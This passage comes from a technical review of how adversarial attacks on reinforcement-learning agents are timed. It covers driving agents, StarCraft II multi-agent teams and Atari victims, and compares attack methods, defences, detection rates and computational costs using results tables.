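| PPO, merging | 83% ± 1 | 83% ± 3 |
| SAC, left turn | 72% ± 13 | 81% ± 4 |
| SAC, merging | 70% ± 4 | 70% ± 3 |
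| TD3, left turn | 39% ± 23 | 81% ± 1 |
| TD3, merging | 66% ± 3 | 56% ± 6 |

The expert improved the attack in all three left-turn tests but not in merging, where it made no real difference against two victims and led to worse results against the third. More than 80% of the total improvement comes from the left-turn test with the TD3 victim. Without an expert, results in that test varied widely between training runs, which suggests that some runs failed to find a good attack. The expert seems most useful for preventing such failures.

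The quality of the expert explains some of the difference between the tasks. Used alone against a PPO victim, the expert caused collisions in 51% of left turns but only 16% of merges. Once an attacker outperforms its expert, it does better if it stops following the expert. Two other methods that use the expert without shrinking the penalty in this way reached 76% and 70% against the PPO victim in merging, below the 83% of the attacker with no expert.

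### Training a driver against rare attacks

A victim learning to resist sparse attacks has the same shortage of useful data. Wei and colleagues alternate between training an attacker with up to five attacks per drive and training the driving agent against it. At most 17% of the steps in a full 30-step drive are attacked, so the agent would rarely learn from them if it sampled its past experience at random. Wei and colleagues therefore store attacked and normal steps separately and draw half of every training batch from each. An attacker trained with a DQN could store and sample its own attacks in the same way.

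At the smallest perturbation size, the resulting agent collided in 3.7% of attacked drives, compared with 32% for the best of the other agents. At the largest, it collided in 39%, compared with 61%. Without attacks, it averaged 11.0 metres per second, while the others averaged 12.6 to 13.0, so some of its safety may come from general caution.

Wei and colleagues found that agents trained under constant attack drove too aggressively, which they attribute to a lack of normal driving experience. This complicates the earlier warning that constant attacks make a retrained driver too conservative.

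## How are attacks timed against teams of agents?

An attacker facing a team has to choose which agent to attack as well as when. Another agent in the team may also repair the damage from a bad move before it gets worse, whereas a lone driving agent has to steer back itself.

Most of the experiments use the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small battles from StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each unit on one side and observes only that unit's surroundings, while the game's built-in program controls the enemy. The team earns reward for damaging and killing enemies and for winning, and researchers usually report how often it wins.

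The attacks mainly target teams trained with the QMIX algorithm. QMIX estimates a value $Q^i$ for each action of agent $i$, then combines the agents' values into a team value $Q^{tot}$ that never falls when one agent's value rises. During play, each agent can therefore take its own highest-valued action without consulting the others.

### How teammates repair the damage

Suppose an attacker can make a soldier walk into enemy fire. The team loses 10 points if nobody helps the soldier, but only 2 if a medic heals the soldier at the next step. If the attacker interferes with the medic when nobody is hurt, the team loses 1 point. Judged separately, the two attacks take a total of 3 points from the team. But if the attacker makes the soldier walk into enemy fire and then stops the medic from healing, the team loses 10.

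This is the same kind of interaction as in the earlier driving example, where a pair of attacks crashed the car, except that the second attack hits a different agent. Having to choose which agents to attack also makes the search larger. With three attacks on a team of ten, each schedule allows 1,000 ways to assign the attacks to agents. Hu and Zhang avoided this choice in their StarCraft experiments by giving the attacker one fixed unit. Zhou and Liu, in *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead search for the most critical agents with differential evolution, a method that creates new candidates from the differences between old ones.

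Teammates don't always limit the damage from an attack, however, and how much they repair depends partly on their training. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers*, describe a battle in which an attack draws one unit away from the fight. A team with ordinary training kept fighting without it and suffered heavy losses, while a team that had trained against attackers retreated and waited for the unit to return.

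### One budget for the whole team

Yuan and colleagues give the attacker a budget of $K$ altered actions per episode. If $a_t^i$ is the action that agent $i$ chose at step $t$ and $\hat a_t^i$ is the one it carried out, the limit is

$$\sum_t\sum_i \mathbb{1}(\hat a_t^i\neq a_t^i)\le K .$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the two actions differ and 0 if they don't, so altering three agents' actions at one step uses three attacks.

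To make the problem manageable, Yuan and colleagues split the attacker into two parts. The first is a learned policy that decides when to attack and which agent to target. At each step, it observes the game's state $s$ and the number of attacks left, $k$, and picks either one agent or "null", which means no attack. The second is a fixed rule that makes the chosen agent take its lowest-valued action.

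They prove that, as with a single fixed victim, this is an ordinary Markov decision process. Its states are the pairs $(s,k)$, and its actions are the agents plus "null". Written like the budgeted recursion, the lowest return the attacker can force is

$$W_k(s)=\min\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[W_k(s')],\;\;\min_i\big(r(s,\hat a^{(i)})+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[W_{k-1}(s'_i)]\big)\Big\}.$$

Here $a$ is the team's normal joint action, and $\hat a^{(i)}$ is the same except that agent $i$ takes its lowest-valued action. The only change from the single-victim version is that the attacker compares agents instead of induced actions. The attacker can still miss attacks that begin with a milder action, as in Hu and Zhang's example.

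### Keeping the attacker from striking too early

To stop an untrained attacker from using up its budget in the opening steps, Yuan and colleagues use a reference distribution, which gives "attack" a small total probability $\delta$ and "null" the rest. The attacker pays a penalty for departing from this distribution, and the best policy under the penalty is

$$v(i\mid s,k)\;\propto\; p_{\text{ref}}(i)\,\exp\!\big(\bar Q(s,k,i)/\lambda\big),$$

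where $\bar Q$ is the attacker's own action value and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

For example, with a team of five and $\delta$ = 5%, each agent gets 1% and "null" gets 95%. Before training, when all the values are about equal, the attacker strikes at one step in 20. It becomes more likely to attack a given agent than to wait only when the value of that attack exceeds the value of waiting by at least $\lambda\ln 95$, or about $4.6\lambda$. This acts like a penalty on each attack, but the attacker's values also depend on $k$, so it can still become more selective as its attacks run out.

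On the 3m map, attackers trained with this penalty did more damage than those trained without it. Plots from two maps show that the penalty spread the attacks more widely over the episode. This is useful evidence about timing because the comparison removes only the penalty, but Yuan and colleagues present the difference only in a chart.

### Evolving a varied set of attackers

A team that trains against one attacker may learn to handle only that attacker's habits. Yuan and colleagues therefore maintain an archive of attackers that are both damaging and different from one another. In each generation, they do the following:

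1. They select several attackers from the archive, favouring those that have reduced the team's return the most.
2. They let these attackers play against the team and update them by reinforcement learning, with a bonus for behaving differently from one another. This update takes the place of mutation in a genetic algorithm.
3. They compare each new attacker with the most similar one in the archive. If the two differ by more than a set amount, the new one joins the archive. Otherwise, they keep one of the two at random.
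4. If the archive is full, they delete its oldest member.

The measure of difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the attackers' choices, averaged over states in which at least one of them strikes. It is zero if both always make the same choice and reaches its maximum, about 0.69, if they never do. Since "null" is one of the choices, two attackers that always target the same agent but at different moments count as different.

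The search doesn't aim for the single most damaging attacker. When two similar attackers compete for a place in the archive, the search picks one at random, and it eventually removes even strong attackers because of their age.

In tests on six SMAC maps, ordinary QMIX teams won about 95% of battles without attacks, 75% under random attacks and 32% against evolved attackers from separate training runs. On the 2s3z map, with a budget of eight, the figures were 92.8%, 78.8% and 26.7%. The evolved attackers choose the agent and the action, as well as the time, more carefully than the random attack does, so the gap between random and evolved attacks doesn't show how much timing alone contributes.

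The team's win rate fell sharply as the attack budget grew. On 2s3z, the team won 59.2% of battles with six altered actions, 26.7% with eight, 12.2% with ten and 2.8% with fourteen. Attacks whose budgets differ by only a few actions are therefore hard to compare fairly.

### The Wolfpack attack

*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack based on how teammates respond when one agent is attacked. The attacker first alters the action of one randomly chosen agent. Over the next few steps, it alters the actions of the agents most likely to help that agent. Like Yuan and colleagues' attackers, it changes actions but not observations.

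If the attacker makes $K_{WP}$ such attacks, each with $t_{WP}$ follow-up steps, the total number of attacked steps is

$$K=K_{WP}\times(t_{WP}+1).$$

Two attacks, each with a first step and three follow-up steps, use $2\times(3+1)=8$ steps. Each attack is a burst, as in some of the jamming experiments, but its target changes after the first step.

The attacker makes each target take the action that lowers the team value $Q^{tot}$ the most. With QMIX, this is the agent's own lowest-valued action, because the team value can't fall when an agent's value rises. Yuan and colleagues' attackers would alter a given agent's action in the same way, so the two methods differ in whom they attack and when.

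To predict which agents will help, the attacker first calculates how far the initial attack lowers the team value:

$$\Delta Q^{tot}=Q^{tot}(s,a)-Q^{tot}(s,\tilde a),$$

where $\tilde a$ is the joint action after the attack. It then works out how one small training update to reduce this loss would change every other agent's action values. A softmax turns each agent's old and new values into probabilities, and the attacker targets the $m$ agents whose probabilities change the most, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If an agent's probabilities for three actions go from 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 to 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10, the divergence is about 0.21. If they go only to 0.68, 0.22 and 0.10, it is about 0.001, and the attacker would pass that agent over.

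The team doesn't learn during the attack, so the update is only a guess about which agents will respond. An agent whose values would change in training might still act as usual at the next step. The attacker could test the guess more directly by predicting the next observations with and without the first attack and checking which agents would act differently.

Even so, the guess worked well in one example on MMM, a map with ten units including a flying medical unit. After an initial attack on agent 8, targeting the four nearest agents left agent 10 free to heal agent 8 and agent 2 free to guard it. The Wolfpack method targeted both agents and two others that were shooting at agent 8's attackers, and agent 8 died. In further tests on MMM and 8m, the method also did more damage than targeting the nearest agents.

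### How the planner picks the moment

The attacker still has to decide when to begin. It trains a transformer, a neural network for sequences, on recorded games to predict future states and observations. With these predictions, it can estimate the total drop in team value from starting an attack at step $t$:

$$\Delta_t=\sum_{l=t}^{t+t_{WP}}\big[Q^{tot}(s_l,a_l)-Q^{tot}(s_l,\tilde a_l)\big].$$

The drops in team value can be added without double counting, even though each one covers all the reward the team would lose later, as long as each state in the sum includes the effects of the earlier attacks. In the example of the soldier and the medic, the first attack lowers the team value by 2, since the medic is expected to help. Once the soldier is hurt, stopping the medic lowers it by another 8. The sum is 10, which is the true damage from the two attacks. Exact team values would give the right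 total for any such sequence, apart from a small correction for discounting, but in practice the attacker has only estimates.

At each step, the attacker estimates this drop for an attack starting now and for one starting at each of the next 19 steps. It then begins an attack with probability

$$P_t=\frac{e^{\hat\Delta_t/T}}{\sum_{l=t}^{t+19}e^{\hat\Delta_l/T}} .$$

The hats mark predicted values, and $T$ is a temperature that controls how strongly the attacker favours the most damaging moment.

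Suppose the attacker looks at only four steps and predicts drops of 2, 1, 1 and 1. At $T=1$, the chance of attacking now is $e^2/(e^2+3e)$, or about 0.48. At $T=10$, it is 0.27, close to the 0.25 of a random choice among the four steps. At $T=0.1$, it is nearly 1. If the predicted drops are instead 1, 1, 1 and 2, the chance of attacking now is 0.17 at $T=1$ and almost zero at $T=0.1$. With a low temperature, the attacker therefore waits for the step with the largest predicted drop.

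Sun and colleagues' critical-point attack can't do this, because it strikes at the first moment that passes its cutoff. But the Wolfpack formula gives the same chance of starting an attack whether the attacker has one left or two, while the best cutoff in the budgeted recursion changes with the number left. The formula can also leave attacks unused. If all 20 predicted drops are equal, the chance of starting an attack is 5% at each step, and about 21% of 30-step battles would pass without one.

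The result also depends on the scale of the rewards, as with the entropy rule for DQN, so the temperature has to suit the game. Lee, Hwang and colleagues use $T=0.5$, which gives a chance of 0.71 in the first four-step example. They chose it because it produced the most robust teams in training, so a lower temperature might do more damage.

Simulating 20 possible attacks at every step takes a lot of computation, so Lee, Hwang and colleagues train a second transformer to predict the 20 drops directly from recent states. The attacker uses only this network in the actual attack. It therefore plans during training but relies on a learned score during the attack, which it can calculate about as quickly as a trained policy can choose an action.

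### What happened in StarCraft II

The table gives the win rates of ordinary QMIX teams, averaged over five training seeds. The evolved attackers use Yuan and colleagues' method. The last column gives the largest number of individual actions the Wolfpack attack can alter, calculated from its settings.

| Map | No attack | Random attack | Evolved attackers | Wolfpack | Attacked steps | Actions Wolfpack can alter |
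|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 98.0% | 80.4% | 54.0% | 39.8% | 8 | 14 |
| 3m | 99.2% | 69.6% | 66.5% | 31.0% | 4 | 4 |
| 3s_vs_3z | 99.2% | 91.4% | 72.4% | 84.4% | 8 | 8 |
| 8m | 97.6% | 69.0% | 71.2% | 11.4% | 4 | 10 |
| MMM | 99.2% | 66.4% | 70.6% | 10.4% | 8 | 26 |
| 1c3s5z | 99.1% | 94.8% | 83.0% | 59.2% | 8 | 26 |
| Average | 98.7% | 78.6% | 69.6% | 39.4% | | |

(For 3m and 3s_vs_3z, the paper's list of settings gives 8 and 4 attacked steps instead of 4 and 8.)

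The Wolfpack attack did the most damage on five of the six maps. It was also the strongest attack on average against teams trained with two related algorithms, VDN and QPLEX. Those teams won 44.1% and 33.1% of their battles against it, respectively.

However, the methods did not have equal budgets as Yuan and colleagues define them. Lee, Hwang and colleagues count attacked steps, so altering four agents at once counts as one attack. On MMM, the Wolfpack attack could alter up to 26 actions in eight steps, while an evolved attacker could alter eight. The biggest gaps between the two methods are on 8m and MMM, where the Wolfpack attack targeted three or four agents at a time.

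The two maps with one follow-up agent allow a fairer comparison, but their results differ. On 3m, the win rate under the Wolfpack attack was less than half the win rate under the evolved attackers. On 3s_vs_3z, the Wolfpack attack did less damage than the evolved attackers. Counting steps may still be reasonable if a defender looks for moments when something is wrong, but a defender who monitors each agent separately would notice the extra altered actions.

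The evolved attackers also seem to have performed poorly in this test. On 8m and MMM, they did slightly less damage than random attacks. In Yuan and colleagues' own experiments, they left QMIX teams with an average win rate of 32% on the same six maps, compared with 39% under the Wolfpack attack. The teams and some of the budgets differed between the two papers, so this doesn't prove that the older method is stronger, but I wouldn't put much weight on the 30-point gap in the averages.

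### Planned steps against random steps

Lee, Hwang and colleagues also ran a version of the Wolfpack attack that starts at random steps. This version makes as many attacks as the original and selects the follow-up agents in the same way, so any difference in damage should come from the timing of the bursts. Few experiments on sparse attacks isolate the effect of timing this cleanly.

The planned version did more damage to ordinary QMIX teams on both maps tested, 8m and MMM. But the paper shows this result only as bars in a chart, without stating the win rates, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. These two maps were also chosen because the methods differed most there, so the planner might help less on the other four.

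Which agent the attacker chooses first seems to matter less than which helpers it chooses. Starting with the agent whose altered action would lower the team value the most, instead of a random agent, made the attack at best slightly stronger. This is probably because the planner and the follow-up attacks produce most of the effect, whichever agent comes first.

In the three battles that Lee, Hwang and colleagues illustrate, the planner started attacking at step 5 or 6. On MMM, it struck one agent at step 6 and four helpers at steps 7 to 9, after which the first agent died without healing or protection. The similar starting times may just reflect when the two sides meet. If so, an attacker that always starts at step 6 might do nearly as well as the planner, and would be a harder baseline to beat than one that attacks at random steps.

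### Learning which agent to attack

Instead of picking the first agent at random, an attacker can learn whom to target. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, train a policy to choose an agent and an induced action at every step. The attack perturbs what that agent observes, so it needs no control over actions once training is over. Each step of training goes as follows:

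1. One network takes in the state of the game and picks an agent.
2. A second network takes in the state and the chosen agent and picks an action to induce.
3. The attacker uses C&W to compute a perturbation that should induce this action and adds it to the agent's observation.
4. The team acts, and the attacker receives the negative of the team's reward.

Splitting the choice between two networks makes the search easier. On 8m, eight agents have 14 actions each, so a single network would choose among 112 combinations. Here the first network chooses among eight agents and the second among 14 actions.

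The attack is black-box, so Chen and colleagues compute the perturbations against a stand-in trained to imitate each agent. They train a second network to distinguish the stand-in's choices from the real agent's, and train the stand-in to make the two harder to distinguish. They cite C&W's 100% success rate, but that doesn't guarantee that a perturbation that works on a stand-in will also work on the real agent.

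The table compares win rates on four SMAC maps when every method attacks at every step.

| Map | No attack | Learned agent and action | Agents chosen by evolutionary search | Fixed agent | Random noise on all agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1c3s5z | 100% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| 8m | 100% | 0% | 17% | 32% | 6% |
| bane_vs_bane | 100% | 22% | 30% | 43% | 16% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 94% | 28% | 31% | 47% | 23% |

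On every map, the learned policy did more damage than the attack on a fixed agent, which suggests that changing targets as the battle develops helps. But the two attacks also compute their perturbations differently, so the choice of agent may not explain the whole gap. On the two largest maps, adding noise to all the agents' observations worked slightly better than attacking one agent at a time.

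Attacking one agent at a time was harder to detect than attacking all of them at once. Chen and colleagues used a detector that looks for unusual actions and measured its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On 27m_vs_30m, the detector scored 0.91 when the attacker perturbed every agent and 0.36 when the learned policy perturbed one at a time.

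The policy must choose an agent and an action at every step, so it can't choose when to attack, and the number of attacks is not limited. Chen and colleagues also tested attacks on only some of the steps, and their method usually still did the most damage. They varied the share of attacked steps as a setting and don't explain how they picked the steps, so these tests show how well the attack works with fewer opportunities, but not whether it can find the best ones.

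The policy could skip a step by picking the action that the agent was already about to take, because C&W would then have nothing to change. But training doesn't encourage it to do this to save attacks, since attacks aren't penalized. Adding a "null" option to the policy's actions and the number of attacks left to its input, as in Yuan and colleagues' process, would let one policy learn which agent to attack, how and when.

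## How good is the evidence that planning and learning beat a simple rule?

Almost every paper on planned or learned timing reports that its method does more damage, or needs fewer attacks, than a simpler one. But besides timing, the methods compared usually differ in which actions they induce, how many times they attack, or how carefully they were tuned.

### What a fair comparison needs

To compare timing alone, a researcher would give two attackers the same victim, perturbation method, size limit and number of attacks. A threshold rule doesn't fix its number of attacks, but the researcher can easily cap it by attacking only at the first $N$ steps that pass the cutoff. For each $N$, the researcher could try 20 cutoffs in practice episodes, keep the most damaging one and test it on new episodes. An attacker that strikes at $N$ random steps would show how much damage to expect without timing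 skill.

Planners often choose which action to induce as well as when to attack, so the effect of each choice should be tested separately. One way is to let the planner pick the steps but, as in the strategically-timed attack, always induce the victim's lowest-ranked action. Any remaining advantage over the simple rule must then come from timing.

A new method can easily beat a badly tuned baseline, because better settings can nearly double an attack's damage. *WMAttack* automatically searches for the best settings of existing attacks, such as perturbation size and the number of optimisation steps. On 26 Atari games, the settings it found reduced the return by an average of 1.03 times its normal size, compared with 0.45 for a random search with the same number of trials. Private Eye inflates the first figure, but without that game the averages are still about 0.79 and 0.41.

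Small tests are also unreliable. If an attack truly causes a crash in 90% of drives, a test of 100 drives will usually give a figure between 84% and 96%. Training adds variation too, since two attackers trained in the same way can end up behaving differently. Running more test episodes doesn't reduce that variation, so a researcher also has to train several attackers.

### How the main studies compare

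| Attack | Simple timing it was compared with | Same victim and kind of attack? | Same number of attacks? | Threshold tuned? | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical-point | Strategically-timed attack | Different induced actions, and a separate victim in TORCS | No, similar damage instead | Only to reach similar damage | 2,000 episodes in TORCS |
| Antagonist | Strategically-timed attack in Atari, none on robots | Different induced actions | No, similar damage instead | Only to reach similar damage | 20 test seeds |
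| Deep-Attack | Strategically-timed attack | Yes | No, a mixed score | Not for that score | 3 tests |
| *Less is More* (driving) | Attack at every step | Yes | No | No threshold rule | 100 episodes |
| Learned jammer | Periodic and greedy jamming | Yes | No, jamming continues until a crash | Fixed settings | 3 training seeds |
| Look-ahead attack on actions | Equal spending at every step | Yes | Same total magnitude | No threshold rule | 10 episodes |
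| Wolfpack | The same bursts at random steps | Yes | Yes | No threshold rule | 5 training seeds for the main results |

None of these studies meets every condition. The Wolfpack experiment comes closest to isolating timing, but its baseline attacks at random steps, which is easier to beat than a threshold rule. Deep-Attack learns only the timing, so it comes nearest to testing a learned schedule against the threshold rule.

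Sun and colleagues compare attacks that do similar damage, which is a reasonable alternative to fixing the number of attacks. But their comparison doesn't control for the action each attack induces. The size of the perturbations also needs checking, because C&W doesn't automatically keep them below a fixed limit.

### What happened when other researchers ran the tests?

Nobody seems to have published an independent rerun of the critical-point attack, the antagonist attack or Deep-Attack. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes both of Sun and colleagues' attacks but doesn't test them. It also leaves out two newer attacks because their code isn't public.

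He and colleagues reran the strategically-timed attack on six Atari games, with four victims per game and full access to each victim's weights. In all 24 tests, it did less damage than applying FGSM at every step. In Pong, for example, the four victims averaged −14.0 points under the strategically-timed attack and −20.2 under constant FGSM. This conflicts with Lin and colleagues' finding that their strategically-timed attack did as much harm as a constant one. He and colleagues blame the difficulty of finding critical frames and setting a suitable threshold, so a better cutoff might have narrowed the gap.

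The same experiments include EDGE, a kind of learned timing that uses a statistical model to find the steps that matter most and then attacks them with C&W. EDGE left the victim with a lower score than the strategically-timed attack's threshold rule did in 22 of the 24 tests. In Chopper Command, the victims scored about 880 to 910 points under EDGE and 1,100 to 1,240 under the threshold rule, compared with 3,560 to 3,860 without an attack.

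This is the broadest independent evidence for learned timing, but it doesn't separate the effect of timing from that of the perturbation. In a Pong test without access to the victims' weights, FGSM at every step left the victims with 18 to 20 points, while EDGE cut their scores to between −9 and −6. Constant FGSM already covered every useful moment, so the gap must come from EDGE's perturbations carrying over to the victims much better, not from its timing.

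The black-box results for some other games are hard to trust because they appear to contain a copying error. Nearly all the average scores in Q\*bert and Space Invaders are identical to those from the white-box tests, as are the average scores for three of the four victims in Seaquest.

### Does a trained schedule work on another game?

A threshold rule needs only a new cutoff to be used in a new game, as long as the victim chooses from a short list of actions. A trained attacker may have learned to pick moments that matter only in the game it was trained on.

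*Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* tests trained attackers on new games and with new perturbation methods. The attacker trained on Pong scores 0.98 there but 0.47 to 0.64 on four other games, and one trained on Seaquest scores 0.04 on Pong. Changing the perturbation method lowers the score much less than changing the game. This makes sense because the important moments in Pong depend on where the ball is, whichever method computes the pixel changes.

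Even the scores of 0.47 to 0.64 don't show that good timing carried over, because an attacker can score 0.5 while striking at every step. The score of 0.04 could mean that the Seaquest attacker hardly ever struck in Pong, or that it struck often and did little damage. Telling these cases apart would require separate figures for the attack rate and the loss of return.

Transferring a learned schedule to another victim playing the same game is a more useful goal for an attacker. The important moments stay roughly the same, so the schedule is more likely to work, but a victim with different habits may make different mistakes after an attack.

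### Do sparse attacks work on victims trained for robustness?

He and colleagues tested the threshold rule and EDGE on Pong agents with several defences. Adversarial training exposes the agent to perturbed observations during training. SA-MDP regularization trains it to keep its action probabilities stable when the observation changes slightly. Game-based training treats the agent and the attacker as players in a game and looks for an equilibrium. A median filter smooths each image before the agent uses it and needs no retraining.

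The table gives the average score over four victims, where 21 is a perfect score. AAT is He and colleagues' own attack, which perturbs every step.

| Defence | No attack | FGSM at every step | Strategically-timed | EDGE | AAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6 | −20.2 | −14.0 | −15.9 | −20.4 |
| Adversarial training | 19.7 | 18.2 | 18.5 | 4.1 | −9.6 |
| SA-MDP regularization | 19.5 | 18.7 | 17.6 | 11.9 | −5.6 |
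| Game-based training | 18.8 | 16.8 | 16.7 | 8.7 | −7.7 |
| Median filter | 19.0 | 18.2 | 18.0 | 16.6 | 3.7 |

The strategically-timed attack took at most about two points from any group of defended victims. Constant FGSM did no better, so the main problem was probably that the perturbations no longer changed the victims' actions, which better timing alone would not fix.

EDGE did much more damage to the retrained victims but almost none to those with a median filter. Such a filter could weaken the critical-point and antagonist attacks, which rely on a few C&W perturbations. An attacker who knew about the filter could include it in the C&W search, which might make the attack somewhat more effective again.

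Li, Pan and Cambria also tried Deep-Attack on adversarially trained victims, but they used the same mixed score. Wei and colleagues' driving agents are more direct evidence that training against a sparse attacker can help.

The victim's memory may also matter. Schott and colleagues cite evidence that recurrent agents, which carry information from one step to the next, are more resilient because perturbing one observation changes only part of the information they act on. Such agents could recover from an isolated attack that would fool an agent without memory.

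### Are fewer attacks really harder to detect?

Papers on sparse attacks, including Sun and colleagues', mostly assume that attacking at fewer time steps is stealthier. *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* relies on earlier papers for this claim. Chen and colleagues measured detection in StarCraft II, but they varied the number of agents attacked, not the number of time steps.

He and colleagues gave two detectors 1,000 altered observations from each attack. In Pong, one detector caught 83% of those from FGSM, 69% from the strategically-timed attack and 45% from AAT. These figures measure how often the detector caught individual altered observations, so they don't show how likely a defender is to notice an attack over a whole game.

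If a detector catches each altered observation 69% of the time, independently of the others, an attacker who alters three observations goes undetected in only 3% of games. AAT is harder to detect at any one step, but it perturbs every step, so the detector would flag it more than 500 times in a 1,250-step game.

Whether three attacks are stealthy therefore depends on the detector's false alarm rate. If the detector never flags a normal observation, a single flag proves an attack, and a defender catches the three-step attacker 97% of the time. If it wrongly flags 1% of normal observations, an ordinary game produces about 12 flags, so a defender might raise the alarm only after 25 flags. Three attacks would add about two flags and go unnoticed, while attacks at a quarter of the steps would add more than 200.

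The assumption is plausible for an imperfect detector, but the size of the advantage depends on the false-alarm rate, which He and colleagues' detection rate leaves out. A proper test would let the defender watch whole episodes, fix the false-alarm rate and vary only the number of attacks. It should also include bursts of attacks, since several flags in a row are more suspicious than the same number spread over a game.

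### What do the newest evaluations test?

*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for agents that use a learned world model and a recurrent memory to control simulated robots. Its sparse attacks occur only at fixed intervals, on every second, fourth or sixth step. Other attacks target the first or second half of an episode. None of these schedules depends on what happens in the episode.

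The benchmark measures the area under a curve of return against perturbation size, scaled so that 1 is a perfect score at every size. The table gives this area for two agents on four tasks, averaged over five ways of computing the perturbation.

| Steps attacked | Share of steps | R2-Dreamer | Dreamer-InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| First half | 50% | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Every second step | 50% | 0.74 | 0.69 |
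| Second half | 50% | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Every fourth step | 25% | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Every sixth step | 17% | 0.95 | 0.93 |

Three of the schedules attack half the steps, so the differences between them come from timing. Attacking early did the most damage. Zhang and colleagues explain that early attacks corrupt the agent's memory, and the error persists after the attack stops. Another reason may be that the agent has more time left to lose reward if it falls over early.

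Attacks at every sixth step did hardly more damage than random noise at the same steps. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the clean observations between attacks let the agent correct its memory. But the result shows only that the agents withstand sparse attacks at arbitrary moments. An attacker who waits for a critical moment, or concentrates the same number of attacks in a burst, might do far more damage. The benchmark's code already checks at each step whether to attack, so a researcher could add a threshold rule or a trained timing policy there.

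AAT's transformer uses the last 5, 10 and 20 steps to generate a perturbation that fits with the earlier ones. To guide the transformer, He and colleagues estimate each perturbation's advantage, meaning how much more it should reduce the victim's future return than a typical perturbation in the same state. A separate network predicts the highest advantage available from the current state.

The attack has no limit on the number of steps and doesn't decide when to strike. An attacker could use the predicted advantage to time its attacks, striking only when it exceeded a cutoff that depended on the number of attacks left. He and colleagues don't try this. The predictor would need retraining, because their data come largely from attacks that continue, whereas a sparse attacker needs to know what happens if it strikes once and then waits.

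*WMAttack* has a setting closer to a timing rule. It can use the same effort at every step, or increase the perturbation size and the number of optimisation steps when the victim strongly prefers one action. The search chose to vary the effort in 23 of 26 Atari games but only 7 of 20 robot-control tasks. The search objective also rewards short running times, so it may have chosen this option partly because it saves computation. This current attack still uses a score much like the 2017 preference gap, but *WMAttack* doesn't compare that score with planned or learned timing.

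### What does better timing cost?

The table excludes the computation needed to find the perturbation, except for the genetic attack and AAT, where this is most of the computation.

| Attack | Before the attack | At each step |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule | Practice episodes to tune the cutoff | One pass through the victim's network |
| Critical-point | A dynamics model trained on 20 million frames | About 600 predictions in TORCS, 74 in Pong |
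| Antagonist | 8 million frames per robot task, again for each budget | One pass through the attacker's network |
| Deep-Attack | Up to 10 million steps | One pass through the attacker's network |
| *Less is More* | 12,000 steps | One pass each through the victim's and the attacker's networks |
| Genetic pixel attack | None | One query, plus up to 400 at an attacked step |
| AAT | 40,000 recorded episodes | One pass, with a perturbation at every step |

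Tuning a threshold also takes many steps in the environment. Testing 20 cutoffs for 50 games each would take 1.25 million steps if a game of Pong lasts 1,250 steps. That is an eighth of Deep-Attack's maximum training time. On the 30-step drives in *Less is More*, the same procedure would take 30,000 steps, more than Fan and colleagues used to train their attacker. For short tasks, learning when to attack can therefore take no more steps than tuning a rule carefully.

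During the attack, speed matters more than the total amount of computation. An Atari game runs at 60 frames per second, and the agent usually acts every four frames, so an attacker has about 67 milliseconds per decision. He and colleagues report average times well under this limit for one perturbation in Pong: 5.3 milliseconds for FGSM, 13.4 for the strategically-timed attack and 1.6 for AAT.

These averages make sparse attacks look slow because they divide the total time, including the time spent checking skipped steps, by the number of perturbations. If the strategically-timed attack struck at a quarter of the steps, 13.4 milliseconds per perturbation would be about 3.4 per step, less than constant FGSM takes. A C&W search is a bigger obstacle because its thousands of passes would take seconds at one millisecond each.
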